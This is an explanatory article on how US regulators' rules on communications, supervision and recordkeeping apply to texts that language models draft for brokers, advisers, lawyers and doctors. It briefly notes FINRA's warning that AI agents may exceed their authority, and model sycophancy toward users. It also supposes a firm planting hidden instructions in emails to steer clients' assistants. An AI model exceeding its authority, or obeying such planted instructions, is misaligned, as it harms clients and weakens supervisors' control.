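# Recordkeeping and supervision rules for AI-drafted communications in regulated professions

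## How regulated professions control what they say, and where language models enter

In the United States, regulators limit what brokers, investment advisers, lawyers, doctors and drug companies can tell the public about their services. They often require a qualified person to check the text, and they can demand copies years later. Most of these rules date from a time when a person wrote every word. Many professionals now use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text on request, to write the first draft of an email, advertisement or web page. An AI-drafted communication is a text that a language model drafts and a professional or firm then sends or publishes, edited or not. The old rules apply to these communications, but how they apply is often much less clear.

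Rule-makers treat these professions differently because clients find their services harder to judge than ordinary goods. Someone who buys a fund on the promise of steady growth may need twenty years to learn that the promise was empty, and even then cannot easily tell bad advice from a bad market. A client who loses a lawsuit seldom knows whether a better lawyer would have won it. By the time the harm shows, the savings are gone or the deadline for an appeal has passed, and compensation may be hard to get. Because punishing false advertising after the fact does little good here, rule-makers added controls that apply before or at publication, along with a duty to keep copies so that an investigator can work out who told the client what.

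### The rule-makers and the four duties

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. It examines investment advisers, who give advice for a fee, and broker-dealers, who trade for customers. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that the agency's priorities for 2027 include fee conflicts and complex products. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory body that writes and enforces rules for its member broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision.

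Each state's highest court, usually working with the state bar or a disciplinary agency, sets rules of conduct for lawyers, including a ban on misleading claims about their services. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and regulates prescription drug advertising, which must present risks as well as benefits. State medical boards license doctors and can suspend or revoke the licence of one who misleads or endangers patients.

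These bodies impose four kinds of duty, and FINRA's rules for brokers contain all of them in a fairly explicit form.

Content standards govern what a text may claim. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* states that communications must be fair and balanced and must not mislead investors. In its published answers on Rule 2210, the main rule on communications, FINRA says that a firm cannot make up for a false post by linking to a correction. It also says that a firm cannot advertise a "target return" on a private investment to retail investors, even if the firm lists the assumptions and risks behind the number.

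FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise how its staff communicate, using a system reasonably designed for its business and written procedures on who checks what. The firm does not have to read every one-to-one email before it is sent, but it must train its staff, document the training and check that they follow the procedures.

A stricter rule generally requires a principal (a person registered with FINRA as qualified to supervise) to approve a promotional text aimed at more than a couple of dozen retail investors before the firm first uses it. FINRA exempts some material, such as posts in interactive online forums and market commentary that promotes nothing. For certain products the firm must also file the text with FINRA, in many cases within ten business days of first use.

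Recordkeeping obliges the firm to keep its communications for a set time and produce them on request.

A FINRA review of 15 firms that paid social media influencers to promote investments shows how these duties fail in practice, even without AI. In 2024, FINRA officials said they had examined more than 1,300 communications and found about 70% of them noncompliant, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA officials weigh firms' use of AI, finfluencers*. Many contained promissory claims about investment success. Some firms had no written procedures for this kind of marketing and kept no records of it. These firms gave influencers talking points and then left them unsupervised, which is roughly how a careless firm uses a language model.

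Other professions combine these duties differently. A doctor doesn't need a colleague to approve a reply to a patient, but generally has to keep clinically relevant messages in the patient's medical record. In most states, a lawyer can publish a web page without prior approval, but can be disciplined if it is misleading.

### How a model produces a draft

A language model works from a prompt, the instructions and material that a user or firm gives it. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the text is complete. The output is the text as the model returns it, before anyone edits or sends it. The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it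 to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well.

This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A fluent false sentence can have a high probability, and people in the field call the result a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

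Their explanation is statistical. Suppose that one uses a model as a judge, sorting statements into valid and false according to how probable the model finds them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is tied to the rate at which it fails as a judge:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are, which tends to be small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model can be expected to produce false output about facts that follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

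Post-training could in principle teach the model to respond "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score than abstaining.

A law firm's record at trial or the fee on an obscure fund may appear in the training data once, or never. If nobody supplies the figure in the prompt, a model asked for a persuasive web page may invent one. Supplying the figure helps, but models also produce what Kalai and colleagues call intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", one model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, when the correct answer is 1. Those trials date from the spring of 2025, and developers have replaced the models since, but FINRA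 was still warning firms about hallucinated errors in December 2026.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable users find these models, adds two other explanations. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof rules out a guarantee of accuracy but doesn't show how often a model will err on, say, fund fact sheets. The other is that human raters in post-training prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree with users. This tendency matters when a marketing department asks for an enthusiastic draft.

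The same prompt can also give different texts. The usual cause is sampling, in which the software draws each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. In practice, outputs still differ at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to servers processing many users' requests together in batches. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add, so the probabilities can vary slightly with how busy the server is. Once a single token changes, the rest of the text may change too.

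Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a test in which Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. In their own experiments on financial tasks, two small models returned the same text every time at that setting, including on a task that produced short client messages with a fixed disclaimer. A much larger model gave consistent output only 12.5% of the time. With 16 runs per condition, the true figure could be between 3.5% and 36%, and five models are too few to establish that size is the cause. Consistent output can also be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

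*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) offers a sensible way to judge whether variation in a model's output matters to a regulator, which is to ask if the differences affect properties that the process depends on. Two emails that differ only in their greeting are interchangeable, but they are not if only one mentions the fee for early withdrawal. A reviewer who has read one output cannot assume that the next is equivalent, and a firm that kept only the prompt cannot count on recovering what the client received by running it again.

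### Assistants, chatbots and agents

The rules' requirements depend a good deal on where human review occurs between a model's output and its reader. A drafting assistant returns its output to a professional, who reviews it before the client sees it and can change it, reject it or send it.

A chatbot that answers clients directly removes this step. Its output reaches the client as final text the moment it appears, so staff can only set limits beforehand and read conversations afterwards. FINRA classifies chatbot messages to investors under its ordinary communication categories, based on the type and number of recipients.

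FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the oversight report it published in December 2025, defines AI agents as systems that can plan, decide and act to complete tasks on a user's behalf. An agent with access to a client list and an email account could choose whom to write to and send the message as well as draft it. FINRA warns that agents may exceed their authority and that their steps can be hard to trace afterwards. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a blog post, Ruppert, the FINRA executive who co-leads its work on generative AI, adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. For example, a junior broker might hesitate to email a widow about a speculative fund on the day of the funeral, but an agent would need a built-in rule to stop it.

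The boundaries between drafting assistants, chatbots and agents are not sharp. Ruppert's list of six agent types seen at firms includes "conversational agents", which both answer questions and carry out tasks. If a user sends every draft from a drafting assistant without reading it, the client is in effect dealing with a chatbot.

### What FINRA has found at its member firms

FINRA (2025) sorted the uses of generative AI that it sees most often at member firms into 14 types. The most common was summarizing documents and extracting information from them. Other types include "content generation and drafting", which covers documents, reports and marketing materials, and question answering through chatbots and virtual assistants. In the same December 2025 report, FINRA noted that firms were concentrating on internal efficiency.

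A quarter of member firms have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, double the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), which covers the report FINRA published on 7 December 2026. The figure counts a firm running a small pilot the same as one whose model drafts every client email, and it misses employees who use a public chatbot without telling anyone. For AI agents, FINRA now suggests narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut them down.

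AI-generated errors do seem to get into material for clients. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports a survey in which more than six in ten financial services professionals believed this had happened. The headline overstates the finding, because the survey measured what individuals believed, not how many firms sent errors or how often.

### "Technology neutral" rules

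*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (FINRA Regulatory Notice 24-09, June 2024) describes FINRA's rules as "intended to be technology neutral", so they apply when a firm uses generative AI just as they apply when it uses any other tool. This holds whether the firm built the model, bought it from a vendor, or uses an AI feature in a product it already had. FINRA expects firms to evaluate such tools before deploying them. A firm that uses one for supervision, for instance to review staff emails, should have policies on the model's reliability and accuracy.

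There is a good case for neutral rules. A firm cannot excuse a misleading advertisement by saying that software wrote it, and FINRA does not have to rewrite its rulebook for each new product. But rules with neutral wording can still depend on facts about human writers. People write slowly enough for a principal to keep up, and an employee can explain later why a sentence is there. Ruppert concedes part of this when he writes that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

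Language models could increase the number of communications that need review. FINRA expected to review about 67,000 public communications in 2024. A single campaign in which a model wrote a separate version for each of 10,000 clients would equal about 15% of that number if the firm had to file every version.

FINRA said that the notice creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. Which rules apply depends on how a firm uses the tool, and FINRA committed only to "consider" further guidance on particular uses. The notice therefore leaves open whether a firm must keep its prompts and rejected drafts, how closely a person must read an output, when two wordings count as one communication, and whether a broker must tell clients that a model wrote the text. At a FINRA conference three months later, someone asked Amy Sochard, then head of its advertising regulation department,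 how FINRA's 2008 guidance on ghostwritten material applied to AI. She said that she had never thought about it, and leaned towards requiring disclosure. Her reply was off the cuff and not binding, but it shows how much detail was still unsettled. The notice does not apply to lawyers, doctors or drug companies, whose own regulators have to work out the same questions.

Four cases put the old rules under strain in different places:

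- A broker-dealer uses a model to promote a fund to 10,000 clients and sends each of them a different wording.
- A law firm publishes a web page on which the model has invented a success rate.
- A drug company runs an advertisement whose AI-drafted text understates one of the drug's risks.
- A doctor answers a patient's message with a reply that a model drafted.

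## When a model's draft becomes a regulated communication

A broker's duties to approve, file and keep a text depend on its legal class, which depends mostly on who receives it and not at all on who or what wrote it. The hard part is applying class definitions from the era of letters and brochures to a program that can write a new version for every reader.

### Brokers

The text of Rule 2210, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, sorts written communications, including electronic ones, into three classes.

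| Class | Who receives the text | Check before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar-day period | A principal must approve it, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar-day period | None required for every text; the firm reviews under its supervisory procedures |
| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors | The firm's written procedures decide |

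Institutional investors include government bodies, employee benefit plans with at least 100 participants, and other FINRA member firms and their registered staff. Everyone else is a retail investor, with or without an account at the firm. The general content standards, such as the ban on misleading claims, apply to all three classes.

The rule counts the people to whom a firm "distributes or makes available" a text, so a public web page is a retail communication even if hardly anyone visits it. FINRA's *Current Rule Definitions*, a guide for firms that file material, gives the example of a brochure that a firm both hands out in person and posts on its website, which the firm should file as a retail communication. If a model writes a seminar talk and a broker delivers it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, FINRA treats the script as a retail communication too.

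The exclusion for internal communications appears only in the definition of an institutional communication, probably because a firm's own brokers are registered persons of a FINRA member and therefore count as institutional investors. Without the exclusion, every memo to the sales desk would fall under the rule. It is unnecessary in the retail and correspondence definitions because internal communications don't reach retail investors.

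A communication is internal only if it stays inside one firm. A model's summary of a new fund is internal while it circulates among the firm's own brokers. If the firm uses the same summary to train brokers at a sister company, FINRA considers it an institutional communication.

### Investment advisers

The SEC works with a single category, the advertisement. Its definition is in Rule 206(4)-1, known as the Marketing Rule, which the agency explained at length in the SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). An advertisement is a direct or indirect communication that an adviser makes to more than one person and that does one of two things:

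- It offers the adviser's securities advice to prospective clients or to investors in a private fund that the adviser runs.
- It offers new advisory services of that kind to current clients or fund investors.

A separate part of the definition covers testimonials and endorsements that the adviser pays for, even if only one person hears them.

The SEC's threshold is two people, while FINRA's is 26. Some commenters asked the SEC to raise its threshold to more than ten or more than 25 people, partly to match FINRA. The SEC refused because advisers might then keep their mailings just below the number to avoid the rule. A couple who share a household count as one person, and so do several employees of one institutional client.

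The SEC's definition of an advertisement excludes general market commentary and routine notes to current clients about their accounts. But if a white paper on the markets ends by describing how the adviser's services can help, the SEC regards that portion as an advertisement. AI models tend to end business writing with an invitation to get in touch, so an adviser who asks for neutral commentary may get a draft whose last paragraph is an advertisement.

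The one-person exception does not apply to communications that include hypothetical performance, meaning results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved. If a model adds a back-tested return to an email for one prospective client, the email is an advertisement unless the client asked for the figure unprompted or is a private fund investor.

Classifying a draft as a regulated communication places a lighter burden on an adviser than on a broker. The SEC proposed requiring advisers to review and approve their advertisements before use, but dropped that requirement from the final rule. An adviser's advertisement must still meet the rule's content conditions, such as treating the risks fairly whenever it mentions a material benefit.

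### Lawyers, drug companies and doctors

The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adopt with changes. Rule 7.1 forbids a lawyer to make a false or misleading communication about the lawyer or the lawyer's services. Rule 7.2 lets lawyers advertise those services through any medium, with conditions such as naming a responsible lawyer or firm. Rule 7.3 covers the narrower category of solicitation, in which a lawyer or firm initiates a communication to a specific person whom the lawyer knows or should know to need legal services in a particular matter, and offers to provide them.

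The law firm's web page with the invented success rate comes under Rule 7.1 as soon as the firm publishes it. The page isn't a solicitation, because it addresses the general public, but letters that a model writes for the firm to each person named in last week's accident reports are. The Model Rules generally allow written solicitations but restrict live contact in person or by telephone when the lawyer's motive is money. They describe live contact as "person-to-person", which leaves some doubt about whether the restriction covers a synthetic voice that calls accident victims.

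Advice to a client about the client's own case falls under the duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision that ABA Formal Opinion 512 applies to generative AI, rather than under the rules on communications about a lawyer's services. Which rules apply depends on the content, not the audience. A memo on a client's lease is advice, but a line in it claiming that the firm wins 90% of lease disputes is also a communication about the firm's services.

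In medicine the speaker matters more:

- **Drug companies.** Federal law divides their promotional material into advertising, such as journal and television advertisements, and labeling. Labeling means the label itself and any written, printed or graphic matter "accompanying" the drug. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948) the Supreme Court held that material can accompany a drug without travelling in the same package, and the FDA counts brochures and mailings as labeling.
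- **Practitioners.** A clinic's own web page comes under state medical boards' advertising rules and the federal ban on deceptive advertising. The FDA's rules on drug promotion don't reach a doctor who praises a drug there independently, though they can if the manufacturer paid for the praise.
- **Messages to patients.** A doctor's reply to a patient is clinical care. Federal privacy rules define marketing as a communication that encourages people to buy or use a product or service, and exempt treatment recommendations unless a third party pays the provider to make them.

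A model-drafted reply that suggests a different blood pressure tablet is part of treatment, but the same reply is marketing if the tablet's manufacturer is paying the clinic to send such replies.

### Drafts that nobody has sent

All these definitions depend on a text going to someone, so a draft that a broker or adviser never sends is usually outside the communication rules. The recordkeeping rules may still require the firm to keep it.

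FINRA also does not apply Rule 2210 to a draft that a firm shows only to people it has engaged to give feedback, provided they know that is the purpose. Under those conditions, a firm can show a focus group ten model-written versions of an advertisement without the rule applying, but the rule does apply if the firm sends them to real customers to see which version gets the most clicks.

Drafts can also become available by accident. A program may save outputs to a folder that clients can open, or a web team may leave a test page at a public address. If an AI agent writes and sends a message in one step, there is no draft stage.

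### Chatbots

FINRA addressed chatbots in May 2024, in item B.4 of its published answers on Rule 2210. A message falls into one of three classes depending on the type and number of its recipients, and the firm must supervise it under the rules for that class.

That answer leaves open what the firm should count. A reply that one client sees looks like correspondence, and lawyers at RumbergerKirk read the rule this way in Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*. They think standard answers that go to more than 25 retail investors a month are likely to be retail communications.

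Their reading fits FINRA's examples of human brokers typing in the chat window of an online meeting. An answer to a live question with fewer than 25 retail investors present is correspondence. A file promoting a new mutual fund, posted to a meeting of more than 25 retail investors, is a retail communication that needs a principal's prior approval and a filing within ten business days.

A chatbot's audience builds up over time. Suppose 40 clients in one month ask what a fund charges for early withdrawal, and the bot words each answer slightly differently. If these answers all count as one communication, it becomes a retail communication when the 26th client receives it. By then, 25 clients have read an answer that no principal approved, so the firm has to guess beforehand which answers will recur and have a principal approve them.

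A firm would be taking a risk if it relied on the exemption from prior approval for posts on an "online interactive electronic forum" for a chatbot's messages. FINRA describes interactive content as typically real-time and involving dialogue, which fits a chatbot well. But a private window with one client is not obviously a forum, and item B.4 doesn't mention the exemption.

For advisers, the SEC excludes extemporaneous, live, oral communications from the definition of an advertisement. It declined to extend the exclusion to text messages and chat because writers have time to edit and reflect that speakers often lack, so chatbot text is not excluded. A voice assistant is harder to classify. Its speech is live and oral, but software can check each sentence before the client hears it, which weakens the reason for the exclusion.

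### Text from third parties and from clients' own tools

A firm can be responsible for information that a third party published. Under the SEC's two tests, an adviser has *adopted* the information if it explicitly or implicitly endorses or approves it after publication, and has become *entangled* with it if it was involved in preparing it. FINRA applies the same ideas to brokers. A firm that lets its brokers direct investors to a third party's presentation on securities has adopted the content, and a firm that paid for or arranged the presentation is entangled with it.

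Text from a firm's own drafting assistant or chatbot is the firm's own communication, even if a vendor built the tool, because the firm sends the text or makes it available. Adoption matters only for AI output that originates elsewhere. If someone asks a public chatbot to name the best adviser in Denver and the adviser it names posts a screenshot of the answer, the adviser has adopted the claim and must be able to substantiate it.

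An adviser can become responsible for other people's words by using a model to edit them. The SEC attributes clients' comments on an adviser's website to the adviser if the adviser suppresses negative comments or gives positive ones priority. It doesn't do so merely because the site allows comments, or because the adviser removes profanity or spam under a neutral written policy. Using a model to condense 200 reviews into one positive paragraph that omits the complaints is much like suppressing negative comments, so the adviser should expect to be held responsible for the paragraph.

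Many clients now have an email program or assistant that summarizes their messages. Suppose a broker's email states a fund's return and its withdrawal fee, but the client's tool mentions only the return in its summary. Neither regulator has addressed this directly. The closest guidance concerns third parties who rework an adviser's marketing material. The SEC does not hold the adviser responsible for changes they made independently and without the adviser's approval. By analogy, the summary isn't the firm's communication, though the original email still is.

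The answer changes if the firm supplies the tool, such as a "summarize" button in its own app, because the firm is then making the summary available. It might also change if the firm planted instructions in its emails to steer clients' assistants towards the favourable parts, because that looks like involvement in preparing the summary.

A firm may not treat a text as institutional if it has reason to believe that the recipient will pass the text, or any excerpt, to retail investors. According to FINRA, the recipient's ability to forward an email is not reason enough, but the firm must follow up on red flags. It is probably a red flag if a broker learns that an institutional client feeds the broker's fund reports into a tool that writes to retail customers, even though the tool's paraphrase may not strictly be an excerpt.

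### Ten thousand wordings

A broker-dealer could realistically send 10,000 clients 10,000 different emails about one fund. FINRA (2025) listed tailoring content to customers' preferences and circumstances among its member firms' uses of generative AI. Rule 2210 counts the recipients of a communication but doesn't define how similar two texts must be to be treated as the same communication.

Under a literal reading of the rule, each email counts as correspondence, since each text went to one retail investor. No principal has to approve the emails in advance, and the firm doesn't file them. Its usual supervision of correspondence still applies. The emails must be fair and balanced, and any fund performance figures need the standard disclosures. But the requirement that a comparison between investments disclose all material differences covers only retail communications, so an email comparing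 the fund with a savings account would only have to meet the general standards.

On the opposite reading, the campaign is one retail communication. The firm made one decision to promote one fund to a mass audience, and it would be odd if changing a few words per client could cancel the approval requirement. This reading is closer to the purpose of the rule but hard to apply, because a principal must approve "each retail communication". At two minutes an email, reading them all would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A principal could instead approve the prompt and a few samples, but then nobody would have approved the text that most clients received.

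Filing would also be awkward, because firms must file retail communications that promote a specific fund. From 2023 to 2025, the median firm among those that filed anything made eight filings, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). Under the strictest version of this reading, one campaign could require 10,000 filings.

FINRA's filing rules contain a possible middle course. A firm need not refile a retail communication that it reuses "without material change", and FINRA has said that a new colour scheme, a new format or a fund's new name is not a material change. If the same test decided when two emails are one communication, the firm would group the 10,000 emails by substance. Emails that differed only in greeting and phrasing would form one group, and those that left out the withdrawal fee would form another. Any group that reached more than 25 clients within 30 days would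 be a retail communication.

Under this test, a firm could hardly avoid the retail class. To keep every group at 25 clients or fewer, it would need at least 400 materially different emails about the same fund. A fund has a limited number of material facts, so a firm that wrote that many versions would probably mislead at least one client.

However, FINRA wrote this test for a different purpose, to decide when a firm must file again after a principal has already approved the text. FINRA's related exclusion for templates is narrow. It allows updated statistics and neutral accounts of market events, but not new sales language. The test also requires the firm to know what all 10,000 emails contain, so the firm must check them in some way before they go out.

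FINRA has not chosen between these readings. In July 2026 it acknowledged that prior approval is challenging to apply to AI-generated retail communications, partly because the standard depends on how widely a text is distributed and whether it promotes something. It proposed a similar risk-based supervisory standard for all classes of communication, with risk factors that include whether a text appears tailored to an individual. The proposal contains no test for when two wordings are one communication. Adopting it would not settle the question, because firms would still have to file many retail communications but no correspondence.

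The SEC has mostly settled when an investment adviser's personalized messages count as advertisements under its Marketing Rule. The rule covers promotions of advisory services such as portfolio management, but not advertisements for registered funds. The SEC wrote that bulk emails and "algorithm-based messages" are subject to the rule because they are widely disseminated, even if each is nominally addressed to one person. Filling in a client's name or other basic details on a template doesn't make a message one-to-one. If an adviser customizes a letter around a stock insert, such as a performance table, the insert is still an advertisement.

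According to a footnote, however, some similarity between one-to-one messages does not bring them under the rule. The argument that emails are merely similar because a model composes each one afresh is weak when one instruction produced the whole mailing, since the emails are then clearly algorithm-based. It is stronger when an adviser uses a model to draft separate replies to clients' individual questions, even if the replies overlap. The SEC suggests that advisers consider procedures for spotting messages that only look individual.

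FINRA could adopt the SEC's approach without rewriting its definitions by explaining that a mass mailing generated from one instruction should be counted as one communication. Until it does, a cautious broker would treat the campaign as a retail communication. The broker could have a principal approve fixed text for every claim about the fund and let the model write only the greeting and other harmless details.

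### A law firm's chatbot

When a chatbot on a law firm's website answers a visitor, it may be unclear whether the reply is advertising for the firm or the start of a legal consultation. For example, a visitor might type that her landlord changed the locks yesterday and ask whether she can sue.

The Florida Bar's nonbinding *Opinion 24-1* (2024) applies the state's lawyer advertising rules to chatbots that talk to prospective clients. Under the opinion, the lawyer is responsible if the bot misleads people or is unduly intrusive or coercive. The lawyer must tell visitors they are talking to an AI program and not to a lawyer or an employee of the firm, and should consider screening questions to identify people who already have a lawyer.

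If the bot replies that the firm handles housing cases and gives a telephone number, only those advertising rules are likely to matter. A reply that she has a good claim and should stop paying rent raises a further problem, because the Florida Bar forbids lawyers to give an AI program any task that might count as practising law. For client intake, the Bar refers lawyers to its older guidance on nonlawyer staff, who may collect facts but must identify themselves as nonlawyers and leave legal questions to the lawyer.

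The firm may also acquire duties to the visitor without knowing it. Under Florida's rules, a consultation has probably occurred if someone submits information about a possible case in response to a lawyer's advertising that invites such submissions without clear warnings limiting the lawyer's obligations. Whether a full lawyer-client relationship exists traditionally depends on what the client reasonably believed, regardless of what the lawyer intended. A sympathetic, fluent chatbot makes that belief easier to form, so The Florida Bar warns against an "overly welcoming" one.

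A conversation with a law firm's chatbot can move from advertising to legal advice in a single message, with no lawyer present to notice. Advertising rules cover what the bot claims about the firm, while a consultation creates duties to the visitor, such as confidentiality, even if she never becomes a client. A disclaimer at the top of the chat window reduces the risk that she misunderstands her relationship with the firm, but it would do little for a visitor who stopped paying her rent on the bot's advice.

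## Which texts must be kept: sent messages, drafts, prompts and outputs

A record is a document that a rule requires a firm or professional to keep for a set time and produce on request. Even an unsent draft can be a record, because the document need not have reached anyone outside the firm.

### Brokers and investment advisers

Four provisions matter most to US securities firms:

| Rule | What the firm must keep | Minimum period |
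|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4), for brokers | Communications received and sent, including internal ones, that relate to the firm's "business as such" | Three years |
| FINRA Rule 2210(b)(4), for brokers | Retail and institutional communications, with details of their approval and use | Three years |
| SEC Rule 204-2(a)(7), for advisers | Written communications about advice, orders, movements of money or securities, and performance | Five years |
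| SEC Rule 204-2(a)(11), for advisers | Advertisements, and other notices or letters to ten or more people | Five years |

Rule 17a-4(b)(4) has the widest wording. It requires "originals of all communications received and copies of all communications sent", along with any approvals of them, and includes "inter-office memoranda and communications". Only the words "business as such" limit its scope. They have been in the rule since 1961 and the SEC has never defined them, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's guide to the agency's plans. The closest thing to guidance is a remark in a 2001 SEC release that whether a firm must keep a message, on paper or electronic, depends on its content and audience.

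The SEC's rule for advisers, Rule 204-2(a)(7), lists subjects instead of relying on a general phrase, and it covers advice "proposed to be given" as well as advice given. It doesn't mention inter-office memoranda, so it is less clear how far it covers an adviser's internal messages. The five-year retention period for advertisements starts at the end of the fiscal year in which the adviser last used the text. If an AI-drafted web page stays up for four years, the adviser must keep a copy for at least nine years after it first appears.

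Rule 2210(b)(4) requires the firm to keep a copy of the text and record the dates of first and last use, the name of the principal who approved it, the date of approval, and the source of any statistical table, chart or graph. If no principal approved the text before first use, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. For correspondence, FINRA's supervision rule similarly requires the archive to show who prepared and who reviewed each outgoing message.

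These details fit a drafting assistant reasonably well, because the broker who edits and sends an email can count as the person who prepared it. They fit a chatbot badly, because no person prepared its answer. A firm could name the employee who runs the chatbot, but FINRA might not accept this.

A broker-dealer that sends 10,000 clients 10,000 differently worded versions of one email must keep all 10,000. The requirement to keep "copies of all communications sent" doesn't allow the firm to keep only a sample. The firm also can't keep the prompt and regenerate the emails later, because a model may return different text the second time. Volume is not much of an objection, since 10,000 emails would add less than 0.04% to the 28 million communications that large firms report keeping on a typical weekday. That figure comes from *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention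 Requirements* (2026), a letter from SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms.

The European Union and the United Kingdom put more weight on client orders than the United States does. Under the EU's MiFID II directive and the UK rules derived from it, an investment firm must record telephone calls and electronic communications that relate to client orders, including those intended to lead to a trade that never happens. It must keep the records for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. A US broker generally has no duty to record calls, because the SEC's rule does not cover speech. EU and UK firms must also keep copies of their marketing, in the UK for anywhere from three years to indefinitely, depending on the product. A prompt asking for an email to confirm that the firm will buy 500 shares for a client relates to an order, unlike a prompt for a newsletter, so European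 firms also have to decide whether a prompt is a communication.

### Client files and medical records

American lawyers have no equivalent of Rule 17a-4. The Model Rules require a lawyer to keep records of a client's money and property for five years after the representation ends, and to hand over the papers the client is entitled to. They don't define the client file or set a retention period for the rest of it. State bars commonly recommend keeping files for five to ten years, and documents such as wills for longer.

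States also disagree about which papers belong to the client. According to ABA Formal Opinion 471 (2015), most follow an "entire file" approach, which presumes the client can have everything, with exceptions for items such as the firm's administrative papers. The rest follow an "end product" approach, which gives the client court filings, signed contracts and correspondence, but usually not drafts or the lawyer's notes.

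A prompt in which a lawyer sets out the facts of an eviction and tries out an argument looks a lot like a lawyer's notes. In an entire-file state the client could plausibly demand it, so a firm whose software deletes prompts after 30 days may be destroying part of the file. The firm could probably delete the prompt safely in an end-product state. Whether the landlord's lawyers could obtain it is a question of privilege. The web page with the invented success rate is not part of any client's file, but some states set separate retention periods for lawyers' advertisements.

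For doctors, what the record must contain depends on its use in treatment. Hospitals that take part in Medicare must keep a record with enough information to support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress and response to treatment. The person responsible for the service must authenticate each entry, and the hospital must keep the record for at least five years. States set the retention periods for doctors' own practices. Texas, for example, requires seven years from the last treatment, and longer for some children. The federal privacy law, HIPAA, sets no retention period for medical records.

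If a doctor sends a model-drafted reply about a patient's blood pressure, the message generally belongs in the chart under the doctor's name. A draft the doctor deletes normally adds nothing a later clinician would need. A draft that changes the doctor's mind, perhaps by pointing out an interaction between two drugs, is a harder case. The reason for the new prescription belongs in the note, but no general rule requires the doctor to keep the draft.

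Lawyers and doctors can often decide what to keep by asking what the client or patient will need. The rule for brokers gives no such guidance, and the dispute over keeping prompts has been most intense in the securities industry.

### Whether prompts and unused outputs are records

Suppose a broker types a prompt asking the firm's drafting assistant to write to a client, Mrs Ortiz, recommending the income fund but not dwelling on the withdrawal fee, because fees make her nervous. The assistant returns three drafts, and the broker edits one and sends it. The firm must keep the email that Mrs Ortiz received. It must also keep the prompt and the two discarded drafts if they count as communications relating to the firm's business as such, and if the requirement covers text that was never sent to a client.

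The argument that a broker's prompt is a communication starts from the wording of Rule 17a-4(b)(4), which covers what the firm sends, whoever receives it. If the broker had emailed the same instruction to a freelance copywriter, the firm would have to keep that email and every draft the copywriter sent back, used or not. When an outside vendor runs the model, the prompt is sent to another company's computers in much the same way.

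The argument against keeping prompts as communications is that usually only a program processes them and no person reads them. Brokers also type searches and spreadsheet formulas into software, and it would be strange to archive those as communications. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), an industry letter asking the SEC to narrow its retention rules, argues that inputs to AI tools and outputs from them "do not qualify as communications between natural persons". However, the words "natural persons" come from the amendments that SIFMA wants the SEC to adopt, not from the current rule. The argument therefore shows how the SEC could exclude prompts more clearly than it shows that they are excluded now.

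Outputs are harder to leave out than prompts, because a person reads them. If authorship matters as little inside the firm as it does under FINRA's rules on messages to the public, text that a broker reads can count as a record even if a program wrote it. An AI agent that emails the sales desk a list of clients to call each morning does what a junior analyst might do, and the firm should keep the list. Three versions of an email in a drafting window are closer to search results, which appear because someone asked for them and vanish when the window closes. This distinction seems right, but a firm that relied on it would be depending on one remark about audience that the SEC made in 2001.

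The phrase "business as such" excludes very little. The instruction about Mrs Ortiz concerns a recommendation to a customer, which is a broker's business on almost any reading, while a request for a birthday message to a colleague is not. Many prompts fall in between, such as a request to summarize a research report for the broker's own use or to make a paragraph more polite. No firm could sort thousands of these a day by hand, so a firm that accepts that prompts are communications will probably keep all of them.

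The content test for advisers is more precise, and the same instruction would easily meet it because it concerns advice the adviser proposes to give. An adviser's better argument against having to keep the instruction is that nobody "sent" it to anyone in the sense that Rule 204-2(a)(7) requires.

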